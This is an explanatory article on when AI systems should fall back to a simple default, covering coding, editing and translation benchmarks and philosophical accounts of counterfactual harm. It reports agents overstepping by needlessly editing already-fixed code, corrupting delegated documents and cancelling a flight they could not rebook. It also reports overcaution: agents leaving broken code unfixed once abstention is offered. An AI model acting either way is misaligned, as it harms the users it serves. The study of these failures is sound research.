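# When an AI system should fall back to a simple default, and how to train and test it to do so

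## What does it mean for an AI system to fall back to a default?

In machine learning, falling back means using a simple option, called the default, in place of an AI system's own output on a given input. For example, a grammar corrector can return a sentence exactly as the writer typed it, a program that repairs software can leave the code alone, and a doctor with an AI adviser can decide without the advice. A gate chooses between the system's output and the default on each input. The gate may be a fixed rule (such as using an edit only if the model's confidence exceeds 0.9), a separately trained component, or a learned behavior of the model itself, such as a grammar corrector copying a good sentence unchanged.

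A gate is needed because the system sometimes does worse than the default. The default is often already right, and in those cases the system can only match it or do worse.

### What the default can be

Grammar correction is the plainest case, because the default is to return the input unchanged. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, often rewrite sentences that are already correct. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) uses the term over-correction for changes a model makes to grammatical text to improve its fluency. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested prompts (written instructions to a model), including one that said to copy any sentence without errors, and all seven models still over-corrected under that prompt.

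The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task after its general training. For grammar correction, each example pairs a sentence with the version the model should return, and the two are identical when the sentence is already correct. The best single fine-tuned corrector that Karpo and Chernodub cite was trained on data in which the share of identical pairs kept rising.

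The damage adds up with longer documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models an editing task and then its exact reverse, ten times over. A faultless model would have returned the original file, but the best models of early 2026 lost about a quarter of the content on average.

In software, the counterpart of an unchanged text is an empty patch, which is a set of code changes with nothing in it. An empty patch is the right answer when somebody has already fixed the bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a benchmark built around this situation.

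A default can also be the model's own first answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had models answer a question and then reconsider without new evidence. Reconsidering may fix a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The default can also come from a cheaper model. Many companies run a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over only if the cheap model's confidence score is low. The main aim is to save money, but keeping the cheap model's answer is sometimes more accurate too. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, points out that escalating raises accuracy only on queries where the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one is right. It lowers accuracy in the reverse case, which is not rare. In *FrugalGPT* (2023), an early study of cascades, GPT-4 was wrong and the cheaper GPT-3 was right on 13% of the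 items in a question-answering dataset.

Sometimes the default is a person working without the system. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their own answers, which improved their accuracy. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had 1,298 members of the British public work through medical scenarios, either with a language model or with whatever they would use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. The three models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all old by now) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases,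 and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. Because the control group could use web search, the default in that trial was not quite an unaided person, and the choice of default can change whether the system appears to help.

The last kind of default is a whole way of behaving, and it needs some vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and then receiving a number, the reward, that grades the result. Its policy is the rule it acts by: for each situation, the probability of taking each available action. Take an automatic telephone help line, whose policy settles when to repeat a question and when to transfer the caller, and give it a reward of 1 for every problem solved and 0 otherwise. Chance enters into every call, so one compares policies by expected value, which means multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up. A policy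 that solves 60% of problems has an expected reward of 0.6 per call. (A language model is a policy as well. The situation is the text so far and the actions are the words that could come next, which is why developers can train language models by reinforcement learning, with a reward that grades the finished answer.)

Suppose the help line already runs on a tolerable policy, and its owner wants a better one but has only a record of past calls and no way to experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method for this case. The method learns a new policy from the record, but where the record has too few examples of an action in some situation, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old policy. The old policy, called the baseline policy, is the default, and the system falls back to it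 action by action.

### Refusal, abstention and deferral

Several terms for holding back are close in meaning to fallback, and the literature often doesn't distinguish them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, whether because the model lacks the knowledge, because nobody could answer the question, or because the request conflicts with human values. This definition is too coarse for deciding whether a system has left anyone worse off, so it helps to look at what the user ends up with.

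Refusal means declining a request for safety or ethical reasons, as in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). A copy-editing program refuses if it will not polish a blackmail letter, even when the grammar is easy to fix. Abstention is broader and covers any case in which the system declines to answer or act, whatever happens next. Deferral passes the case to another decision-maker, such as a human editor. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the idea of training a model to defer. This generalises training a model to reject hard cases by also taking into account the larger system around the model, including whoever receives the cases it passes on. Fallback always delivers the default's output for that input, which one can score in the same way as the system's own output.

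These terms can overlap. When a copy-editing program abstains on a sentence, it leaves the sentence unchanged, which is also its default. A question-answering system that abstains gives no answer, which may well be worse than its default if that default is a cheaper model's answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) describes a gate that acts when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise uses a safe default. Its examples of safe defaults include a plain popularity ranking and manual review, which is also a form of deferral.

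The word "defer" can also be confusing in cascades, where engineers say that the small model "defers" to the large one. If the small model's answer is the default, the system falls back to it by not deferring.

### A copy-editing example

Suppose an automatic copy-editor goes through 1,000 sentences from a well-kept website, 900 of them correct and 100 faulty. It repairs 70 of the faulty sentences and leaves the other 30 unchanged. It also spoils 90 of the correct ones by distorting their meaning or adding an error.

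| | Correct afterwards | Faulty afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Faulty before | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The editor fixes most of the errors it meets but damages one in ten correct sentences, so the text went from 900 correct sentences to 880. Returning the text unchanged would have left 20 more sentences correct.

Four measures describe what happened. The recovery rate is the share of the default's failures that the system corrects, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The conditional harm rate is the share of the default's successes that the system spoils, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The plain harm rate divides the same 90 by all 1,000 inputs, which gives 9%. The two harm rates are easy to confuse, and authors do not agree on the names (Zhang's HarmRate is the conditional one). Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system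 acts instead of falling back. The term comes from classification, where *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the probability that the system does not reject an input. A copy-editor acts when it alters a sentence. Assuming this one altered only the 70 sentences it corrected and the 90 it spoiled, its coverage is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%.

How much spoiling could the editor afford? Write *a* for the share of inputs on which the default succeeds, *r* for the recovery rate and *h* for the conditional harm rate. Zhang gives the change in accuracy as

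(1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*.

With the editor's numbers that is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.1, or −0.02. This is an expected value: pick a sentence at random, score +1 for a repair and −1 for a spoiled sentence, and the editor's average score is minus two hundredths. The editor breaks even when *h* = *r* × (1 − *a*) / *a*, which comes to 70/900, or about 7.8%. Even an editor that repaired every single fault could spoil no more than 11.1% of the correct sentences. And if 990 sentences in the 1,000 had been correct to begin with, the 70% editor would have to keep its conditional harm rate under about 0.7%. (All of this lets one repair cancel one spoiled sentence. A writer who minds the spoiled ones more will want a stricter limit.)

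Whether a system helps therefore depends on how good the default was, as well as on the two rates. Two of Zhang's results on reconsidered answers show this, because the recovery rate is 35.0% in both. Llama-3.1-8B spoiled 19.1% of its correct first answers on a set of arithmetic problems but still gained 25.5 percentage points, because only 17% of its first answers were correct. Llama-3.1-70B spoiled just 5.4% on a reading-comprehension test but lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were already correct, which is close to the copy-editor's situation.

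The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues started from a weaker default. Of 736 decisions, 498 were right before and after the advice, 23 went from right to wrong, 110 went from wrong to right and 105 stayed wrong. That makes a recovery rate of 51%, a conditional harm rate of 4.4% and a harm rate of 3.1%, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Apply the same two rates to a group of doctors who are right more than about 92% of the time unaided, and the advice would lower their accuracy. (Real experts might of course resist bad advice better, so the rates would probably not carry over unchanged.)

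The copy-editing numbers are invented, but the setting is realistic. Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains*, collected text from websites, found far fewer errors in it than in learners' essays, and showed that the best correctors of the time had trouble with it. Later models have the same trouble. When Goto and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on part of that website text, only about 20% of its edits matched those of the human annotators, compared with 52% on a benchmark of student essays. These figures don't give a harm rate, because an unwanted edit such as a needless synonym can leave a sentence correct, but they differ in the direction the formula predicts.

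### The editor that never edits

An idle editor, which returns every sentence unchanged, has a harm rate and a conditional harm rate of zero, but its recovery rate and coverage are also zero. On the website text, it does better than the working editor by 20 sentences. On 1,000 sentences from learners' essays, half of them faulty, the working editor would repair 350 and spoil 50 if its rates hold, for a net gain of 300, while the idle editor would gain nothing. A test that counted only harm would rank the idle editor first on both texts.

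Discouraging an AI system from making needless changes can also lead it to make fewer of the needed ones. When Karpo and Chernodub told their models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, the edits became more accurate, but the share of needed corrections the models made fell by 6 to 22 percentage points.

*DoGBench* (2026) shows both failures in coding agents, which are language models that read and change software with little supervision. The agents had to decide whether a piece of software's user documentation needed an update, and in 82 of the 117 cases it did. A needless update buries useful guidance and takes up the maintainers' time. GPT-5.5 decided correctly in 79 of the 82 cases that needed an update but in only 10 of the 35 that did not, for 89 right decisions in all. An agent that always wrote an update would have made 82. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 tied at 95 right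 decisions, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed 4 necessary updates and made 18 needless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 17 and made 5.

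## How often do AI systems make things worse than leaving them alone?

Nobody has measured this for AI use in general, because ordinary work rarely leaves a record of what would have happened without the system. Researchers have instead built tests where they know how much change is needed, often none, and counted how often models change too much. In one test, coding agents from early 2026 needlessly changed working code in 35 to 65% of cases. Like the document losses that Laban and colleagues found, that figure comes from a test designed to expose this kind of failure, so it does not measure how often AI systems do harm in everyday use.

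### Bugs that somebody has already fixed

FixedBench, a benchmark by Gloaguen and colleagues, uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Each report comes with the patch that the project's developers accepted. Agents normally get the report and the broken code, but in FixedBench the developers' patch has already been applied, so the correct response is an empty patch. Agents may add tests, comments or documentation, but any other change to the code counts as a failure.

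The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B. Each ran in its developer's own agent software, which lets a model read files, run code and make edits. GPT-5.3 Codex also ran in Sorcar, an open-source alternative. The fix was the latest entry in the project's version history, where an agent could find it. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in only 65.0% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5%. Gemini 3 Pro did so least often, in 36.5% of cases, according to *Coding Agents Are 'Fixing' Correct Code* (2026), a blog post about the results.

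Gloaguen and colleagues use the term "action bias" for this tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right. They tried four prompts to see how much this bias depends on the instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
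| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The large gains came only when the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to change nothing. None of the prompts noticeably reduced the share of real bugs the agents fixed when given the original, broken code.

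The logs of Sonnet 4.6's actions help to explain this. Gloaguen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label what happened in each run, after checking its labels against their own reading of 50 runs (80.5% of the labels it assigned were right, and it found 75.0% of those it should have). When given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 looked at the version history in 63.8% of the runs that ended well and 31.4% of those that ended in a needless edit. Agents that check do better, but checking isn't enough. Sonnet 4.6 noted that the bug was gone about equally often under the third and fourth prompts (79.5% and 81.0% of runs), but it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs under the third, compared with 80.5% under the fourth.

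Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem, because the tasks developers use for reinforcement learning nearly always require a patch. This explanation seems plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

More reasoning made little difference. As GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort increased from low to extra high in four steps, its rate of correct abstention went from 61.5% to 65.8%, a change well within the margin of error. The main experiment also used extra-high effort and got 60.5%, so two runs at what appears to be the same setting differed by more than the whole rise.

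Better evidence helped somewhat. Sonnet 4.6 abstained correctly in 72.7% of cases when the project already contained a test for the bug. That fell to 50.0% when the agent had no version history and had to install the software it needed.

The figures also depend on the projects sampled. ETH SRI Lab, which created FixedBench, published results on a different set of 235 tasks, more than half of them from newer and less well-known projects. The Claude models and GLM-5 submitted an empty patch about half the time, while most other models did so less than 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini did so 24% of the time, or 77% with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Skill at fixing bugs did not predict how well a model did, but models that object to nonsensical requests in other tests also did better here.

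An agent with a severe action bias can easily be worth having, as a rough version of the break-even calculation from the copy-editing example shows. On the original tasks, with the bug still present, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72% of the bugs. It made a needless edit on 35% of the stale reports. If one needless edit cancels one fixed bug, the agent does better than an idle one unless more than about two-thirds of incoming reports are stale. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates make up as much as 49% of bug reports, and a duplicate may describe a bug that is still there.

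That calculation is crude because it ignores the damage from failed patches to real bugs. It may also overstate the harm the agent does, since FixedBench counts needless edits rather than broken programs, and 47.1% of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs included an edit that didn't change the code's behavior. Such an edit takes up a reviewer's time, but it is much less harmful than a new bug.

### Bugs that somebody has fixed badly

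The prompt that offered abstention worked well when no change was needed, but it also made agents more likely to do nothing when the code was still broken. Gloaguen and colleagues had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, try to fix a set of bugs, kept 150 patches that did not work, and gave the patched code to the stronger agents with the original bug reports. With only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made no meaningful edit in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that offered abstention, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

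Sonnet 4.6 resolved only 8.7% of these bugs with the plain report and 6.0% with the abstention prompt. It resolved 27.3% of the same bugs when the failed patch was absent, so the agent did worse starting from a bad fix than from no fix.

Given the plain report, Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone 65.0% of the time when it really had been fixed and 70.7% of the time when it was broken. With the abstention prompt, those rates rose to 80.5% and 81.3%. GPT-5.4 mini was clearly more likely to leave the code alone when it was broken. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the prompt made the agents more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling when an edit was needed. The agents may have relied on seeing a fix in the history, whether or not it worked. If so, "action bias" describes only part of the problem.

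A benchmark can detect this by pairing each case for acting with a nearly identical case for holding back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs, in which an agent works with simulated files, bookings and other services. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 draft. It should hold back in the version where the official registry lists 2025 as the approved year. An agent gets credit only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and deciding at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

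The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than any in FixedBench. Some agents caused harm before declining, for example by cancelling a flight before finding out that they could not rebook the passenger. The scoring is stricter than a do-no-harm criterion because an agent has to refuse explicitly or ask a question. An agent that stopped silently and changed nothing would get no credit, although its user might be no worse off.

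### Later coding agents

FixedBench's results only cover models up to early 2026. The *DoGBench* results on documentation showed that later agents still differ widely in how readily they make needless changes.

The largest study of later models instead measures how much an agent changes beyond what a real task requires. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They removed one block of changes at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

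On SWE-benchVerified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may well welcome. On average, about 11% of the models' blocks of actual code were unneeded, compared with nearly 14% of the developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left more.

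The comparison with developers depends on the check used. Tests miss some behavior that matters, so Goel and colleagues ran a second check that uses the developer's patch to decide whether a block of code was needed after all. On that check, the agents did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers. The check probably favors the developers because it judges code against their own patches, so it remains unclear who over-edits more. It is clearer that the unneeded code isn't harmless, since 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed what the program does, for instance by raising an error on some nearby input.

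Models that solve more tasks do not necessarily over-edit less. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solved was unrelated to how much unneeded code it left. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

The 11% is not comparable with FixedBench's 35 to 65%, so the difference is not evidence that agents have improved. Goel and colleagues studied only patches that solved a task, so every case called for an edit. Their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would submit an empty patch for a stale report.

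### Documents edited and edited back

Errors in code are relatively easy to find because code comes with tests, but most documents have none, and checking an edited ledger or recipe by hand is slow. DELEGATE-52, the benchmark by Laban and colleagues, avoids this manual checking by using round trips, in which the model makes an edit and then reverses it. In one round trip, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merges them back into one file in date order. The original document serves as the reference answer, so nobody has to write one.

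The benchmark has 310 sets of documents and tasks from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and subtitling. Each run consists of twenty edits, and the model makes each one with no memory of the earlier ones. Each field has its own scoring program, which compares the final document with the original. The recipe program deducts points if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

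All 19 models, from six developers, lost content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. The average loss was 25% for these three and 50% for all 19. The main exception was Python code, where 17 of the models kept at least 98%.

Most of the average 25% loss came from large, sudden failures rather than gradual erosion. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in about 62% of its runs, so someone using it would often get through twenty edits without one and may be unprepared when one happens. The strongest models' errors are also hard to spot. Weak models mostly deleted content, whereas about three-quarters of the Claude models' losses came from content that was still there but wrong.

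Several things made the losses larger:

- Giving the models tools to edit files and run code cost them another 6 points on average, though only 3 for GPT-5.4. The agent software was basic.
- GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and 59.9% of those ten times as long.
- Variety hurt more than repetition. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% when it repeated one pair of edits ten times, but 67% when the edits varied.

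The score measures only damage, so a model that ignored every instruction and returned the file untouched would get 100%. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 individual edits, and it judged that the model had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of them. But the design still leaves out the benefit of editing, because the second instruction undoes whatever the first one achieved. A real user who wants the accounts split by expense may prefer a split with one wrong figure to no split, though perhaps not if the figure goes into a tax return. DELEGATE-52 shows how much damage an editor does, but deciding whether to use it also requires knowing how much its edits help.

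Twenty edits without anyone checking the result is also an extreme case. After a single round trip, the three best models had lost 3 to 6%.

Laban and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, made some of these points themselves after the paper attracted attention. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and a diagnostic tool, and says it does not measure task success or what users end up with. It adds that commercial products can reduce the losses with verification steps, specialized tools and human oversight. This is reasonable, but Microsoft sells such products and the note gives no measurements of them.

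Later models probably do better. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and 16 months later GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. The published scores stop in March 2026, so any estimate of how far the losses have fallen since then is a guess.

### Translators who change more than the models

Not every study finds that models edit too much. *LangMark* (2025) contains about 207,000 short English passages from a software company's marketing documents, each with a machine translation into one of seven languages and a professional linguist's correction of that translation. Eight models from 2024 corrected the machine translations in part of the collection, and all eight made fewer edits than the linguists.

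This looks like the opposite of action bias, but the setup may partly explain it. The prompt told the models that a translation might need no changes, much like the FixedBench prompt that raised abstention. The linguists also had glossaries and style guides, while the models had only 20 similar examples, so some of the linguists' edits may have corrected errors that a model had no way of recognizing.

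A model that makes few edits in total can still make needless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both edited less than a human would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the faulty passages than most models did, but it often changed good ones too, and in all seven languages its versions ended up further from the linguists' than the untouched machine translation was. GPT-4o edited less often and more accurately, and it beat the untouched translation in six of the seven languages.

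*LangMark* is closer to everyday use than FixedBench or DELEGATE-52 in one respect, because its good and faulty passages appear in the proportions in which a real translation system produced them. Its weakness is that it scores how closely the wording matches one linguist's version, so a model would lose points for a different but equally good phrase. The default was also unusually strong because the machine translation came from a system built for that company. A general-purpose translator would have left the models more to fix.

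Asking people directly avoids the need for a reference answer. *HALO* (2026) tested proactive agents, which decide for themselves when to offer help, by having human annotators judge whether stepping in or staying silent was acceptable at each point. One Gemini model stepped in 29 percentage points more often than another, and its choices were judged acceptable 15 points less often. Of two Qwen models, the more active one stepped in 27 points more often, but its choices were judged acceptable 14 points more often. The less active Qwen model had missed occasions when people wanted help, while the more active Gemini model mainly added unwanted interruptions.

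## Which default should harm be measured against?

The best default is usually what the person would have had without the system. But if somebody owed them something better, the default is what they were owed. Much of the disagreement about harm comes from cases where the two differ.

The copy-editor in the earlier example left 880 of 1,000 sentences correct. The table compares it with five possible defaults, again with invented numbers.

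| Default | Correct sentences | Copy-editor's difference |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing: the text stays as it is | 900 | −20 |
| The status quo: an older program the site already runs | 850 | +30 |
| The best cheap method: a spell-checker that repairs 15 faults and spoils nothing | 915 | −35 |
| What the owner could do alone: an hour of proofreading | 960 | −80 |
| Standard care: a professional copy-editor | 985 | −105 |

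If the site has no editor yet, doing nothing and the status quo are the same default. If it already runs the older program, replacing that program with the new one gains 30 sentences, but switching the older program off without replacing it gains 50. The owner could truthfully report that the new program improved the site, even though the site would be better with no editor.

Comparing against the spell-checker shows whether a more elaborate system is worth using. The last two defaults are harder to beat, and comparing against them can be unfair. Proofreading takes an hour of the owner's time, and the professional costs money. If the owner would never have spent that hour, the result without the system would not have been 960 correct sentences. A fair comparison would either count the time and money or apply these defaults only to people who would really have chosen them.

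### Harm as a comparison

Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this definition into a formula, but compared the action with a default action, which need not be inaction, instead of with the action's absence.

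Write *a* for the action, *x* for the circumstances beforehand (a patient's medical history, say), *y* for the outcome and ā for the default action. *U* is the person's utility, a number for how good a result is for them. The harm that the action did, once the outcome is known, is

h(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(ā, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}.

The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default might have produced, and P is the probability that the default would have produced *y*′, given what actually happened. Each probability is multiplied by how much better off the person would have been under *y*′, or by zero if they would not have been better off. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes.

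Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an action minus that of the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. For the copy-editor, if a correct sentence has utility 1 and a faulty one 0, and the default is the unchanged text, the expected benefit is 0.07 and the expected harm is 0.09 (the harm rate), so the difference is the −0.02 found earlier.

For an edited sentence, the original shows what the default would have produced, but nobody can observe both what happened to a patient under a treatment and what would have happened without it. A clinical trial gives survival rates for two groups, but it doesn't show which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived. Calculating harm therefore requires a causal model, meaning a set of assumptions about how actions and chance together produce outcomes.

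The need for a causal model also limits what ordinary training can achieve. Most machine learning maximizes a score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any such score the environment can change in a way that means maximizing the score can lead to needless harm. Harm is needless here if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good on average. This limit matters less when the default's output is available, as in copy-editing, because a grader can score it alongside the system's output.

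### One treatment and three defaults

Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so survival rates can't distinguish them.

Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms no one, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half the patients would have survived untreated and the treatment kills a fifth of those.

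Suppose clinical guidelines prescribe treatment 2, and a doctor follows them and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the default is what the guidelines prescribe, the harm is zero, because the doctor took the default action. If the default is no treatment, the harm is 0.5, because a patient who died this way had an even chance of surviving untreated. Richens and colleagues think both comparisons are legitimate, the one with no treatment for judging whether the drug hurt the patient and the one with standard care for judging whether the doctor was negligent.

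The table gives the expected harm of each option, measured against each default. The 0.1 comes from Richens and colleagues. The other values follow from the same numbers if treatment 2 is equally likely to kill a patient whatever would have happened to them otherwise.

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
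| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

The diagonal entries are zero by definition, since an action can't do worse than itself. Treatment 1 can't hurt anyone compared with no treatment, but it has an expected harm of 0.16 when treatment 2 is the default, because some of the patients who die after treatment 1 would have lived with treatment 2.

### When doing nothing counts as harm

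Read literally, the counterfactual account counts every favor a person doesn't do as a harm. Philosophers call this the omission problem. In an example they often use, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs, which would make him happier, but decides against it. Most people would say that Alice failed to benefit Bob, not that she harmed him.

Richens and colleagues reply that Alice has no duty to give Bob anything, so the default is that she gives him nothing, and the harm is zero. If she were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and withholding them would harm him. Like Alice, a bystander who walks past a sick patient does no harm by this definition, though they may still deserve blame. A doctor who ought to have given treatment 1 but gave nothing causes an expected harm of 0.30.

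*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) makes the same point with a restaurant tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, it sounds natural to say that a customer who leaves nothing has harmed the waiter. It doesn't sound natural in a country where nobody expects a tip, even though the customer does the same thing and the waiter loses the same amount of money.

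An AI system is often more like the clerk than the bystander. Someone who has paid for copy-editing is owed more than their own text back, so the idle editor fails them even though its harm rate is zero. Inaction can also leave people worse off than if they had no system. Someone who waits an hour for an agent that silently does nothing could have asked a colleague in that time.

### A default utility instead of a default action

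Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, taking the default action can never count as harm. Their example is also a doctor, who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident and while doing the right thing. The objection applies to any AI system that falls back to a default, because under this definition a gate that always chose a bad default would be counted as causing no harm.

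Richens and colleagues reply to this in their own allergy case by measuring harm against no treatment instead. This works only if somebody thinks to make that second comparison.

Beckers and colleagues avoid the problem by using a default utility, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. It need not be the result of any particular action. On their definition, an action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

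- The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- There is an alternative action such that taking the actual one instead caused this outcome instead of a better one.

They add a third condition for what they call strict harm: simply switching to the alternative would not have left the person worse off.

An action can cause harm even if things would have been no better without it, because a second threat may have been waiting. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died that day even without the heart attack, so if we only compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, we miss the harm. Beckers and colleagues instead use Halpern's theory of actual causation, which lets us keep some facts as they really were while we change the action. The cannonball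 did not in fact kill Batman. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

Richens and colleagues handle such cases by ignoring some routes through which an action affects the outcome. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have done so, they leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve's behavior. Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled rule for which routes to leave out, which gives whoever builds the model too much freedom.

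Their own definition also depends on how one describes the options, as they show with a self-driving car. The car finds a stationary vehicle in its path, eight seconds away. Its rules allow a driver ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, in the driver's seat. Bob is hurt, but less badly than he would have been in a collision with the vehicle. If the car could only hit the fence or carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that he would have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is therefore about whether the alternatives should include what the user could have done alone, which the formal definition leaves open.

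A dispute over a missed brain tumor has the same form. An AI system reads scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but it overlooks an operable tumor that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the outcome with a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. (The next section takes up whether a better average can excuse individual losses.)

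Default utilities have problems too, and Richens and colleagues illustrate one with another version of the golf clubs example. Alice keeps her clubs, as she is entitled to, not knowing that Eve plans to rob Bob and would not dare to if he were holding a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility has to be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But then Alice's choice also meets both of Beckers and colleagues' conditions, so by their definition she harmed Bob as well. They do allow the default utility to vary with the circumstances, but that doesn't obviously help, since Alice and Eve act in the same circumstances. An AI assistant judged this way would be responsible for every misfortune it could have prevented, including those it could not have foreseen.

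A default action is more practical than a default utility for deciding when a system should fall back, because the system has to be able to carry out the fallback, and a developer can run it and score the result. A default utility is useful for checking whether the default action is good enough. If the unchanged text or the old policy regularly leaves people worse off than they could reasonably expect, the developer should find a better default.

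### Does a default favor whatever is already there?

Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an existing arrangement just because it exists. A do-no-harm criterion can build this bias into a system, but only if it gives losses more weight than gains. With equal weights, the choice of default affects which actions count as harmful but not which action is best, because subtracting the same number, the default's expected utility, from every option's expected utility doesn't change their order.

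Richens and colleagues want losses to count for more than gains. They subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is called harm aversion, so it takes 1 + λ units of extra benefit to make up for one unit of extra harm. The harm weight, *w*, is 1 + λ. If *w* is above 1, a hospital should keep whichever of treatments 1 and 2 it already uses, even though both save 80% of patients.

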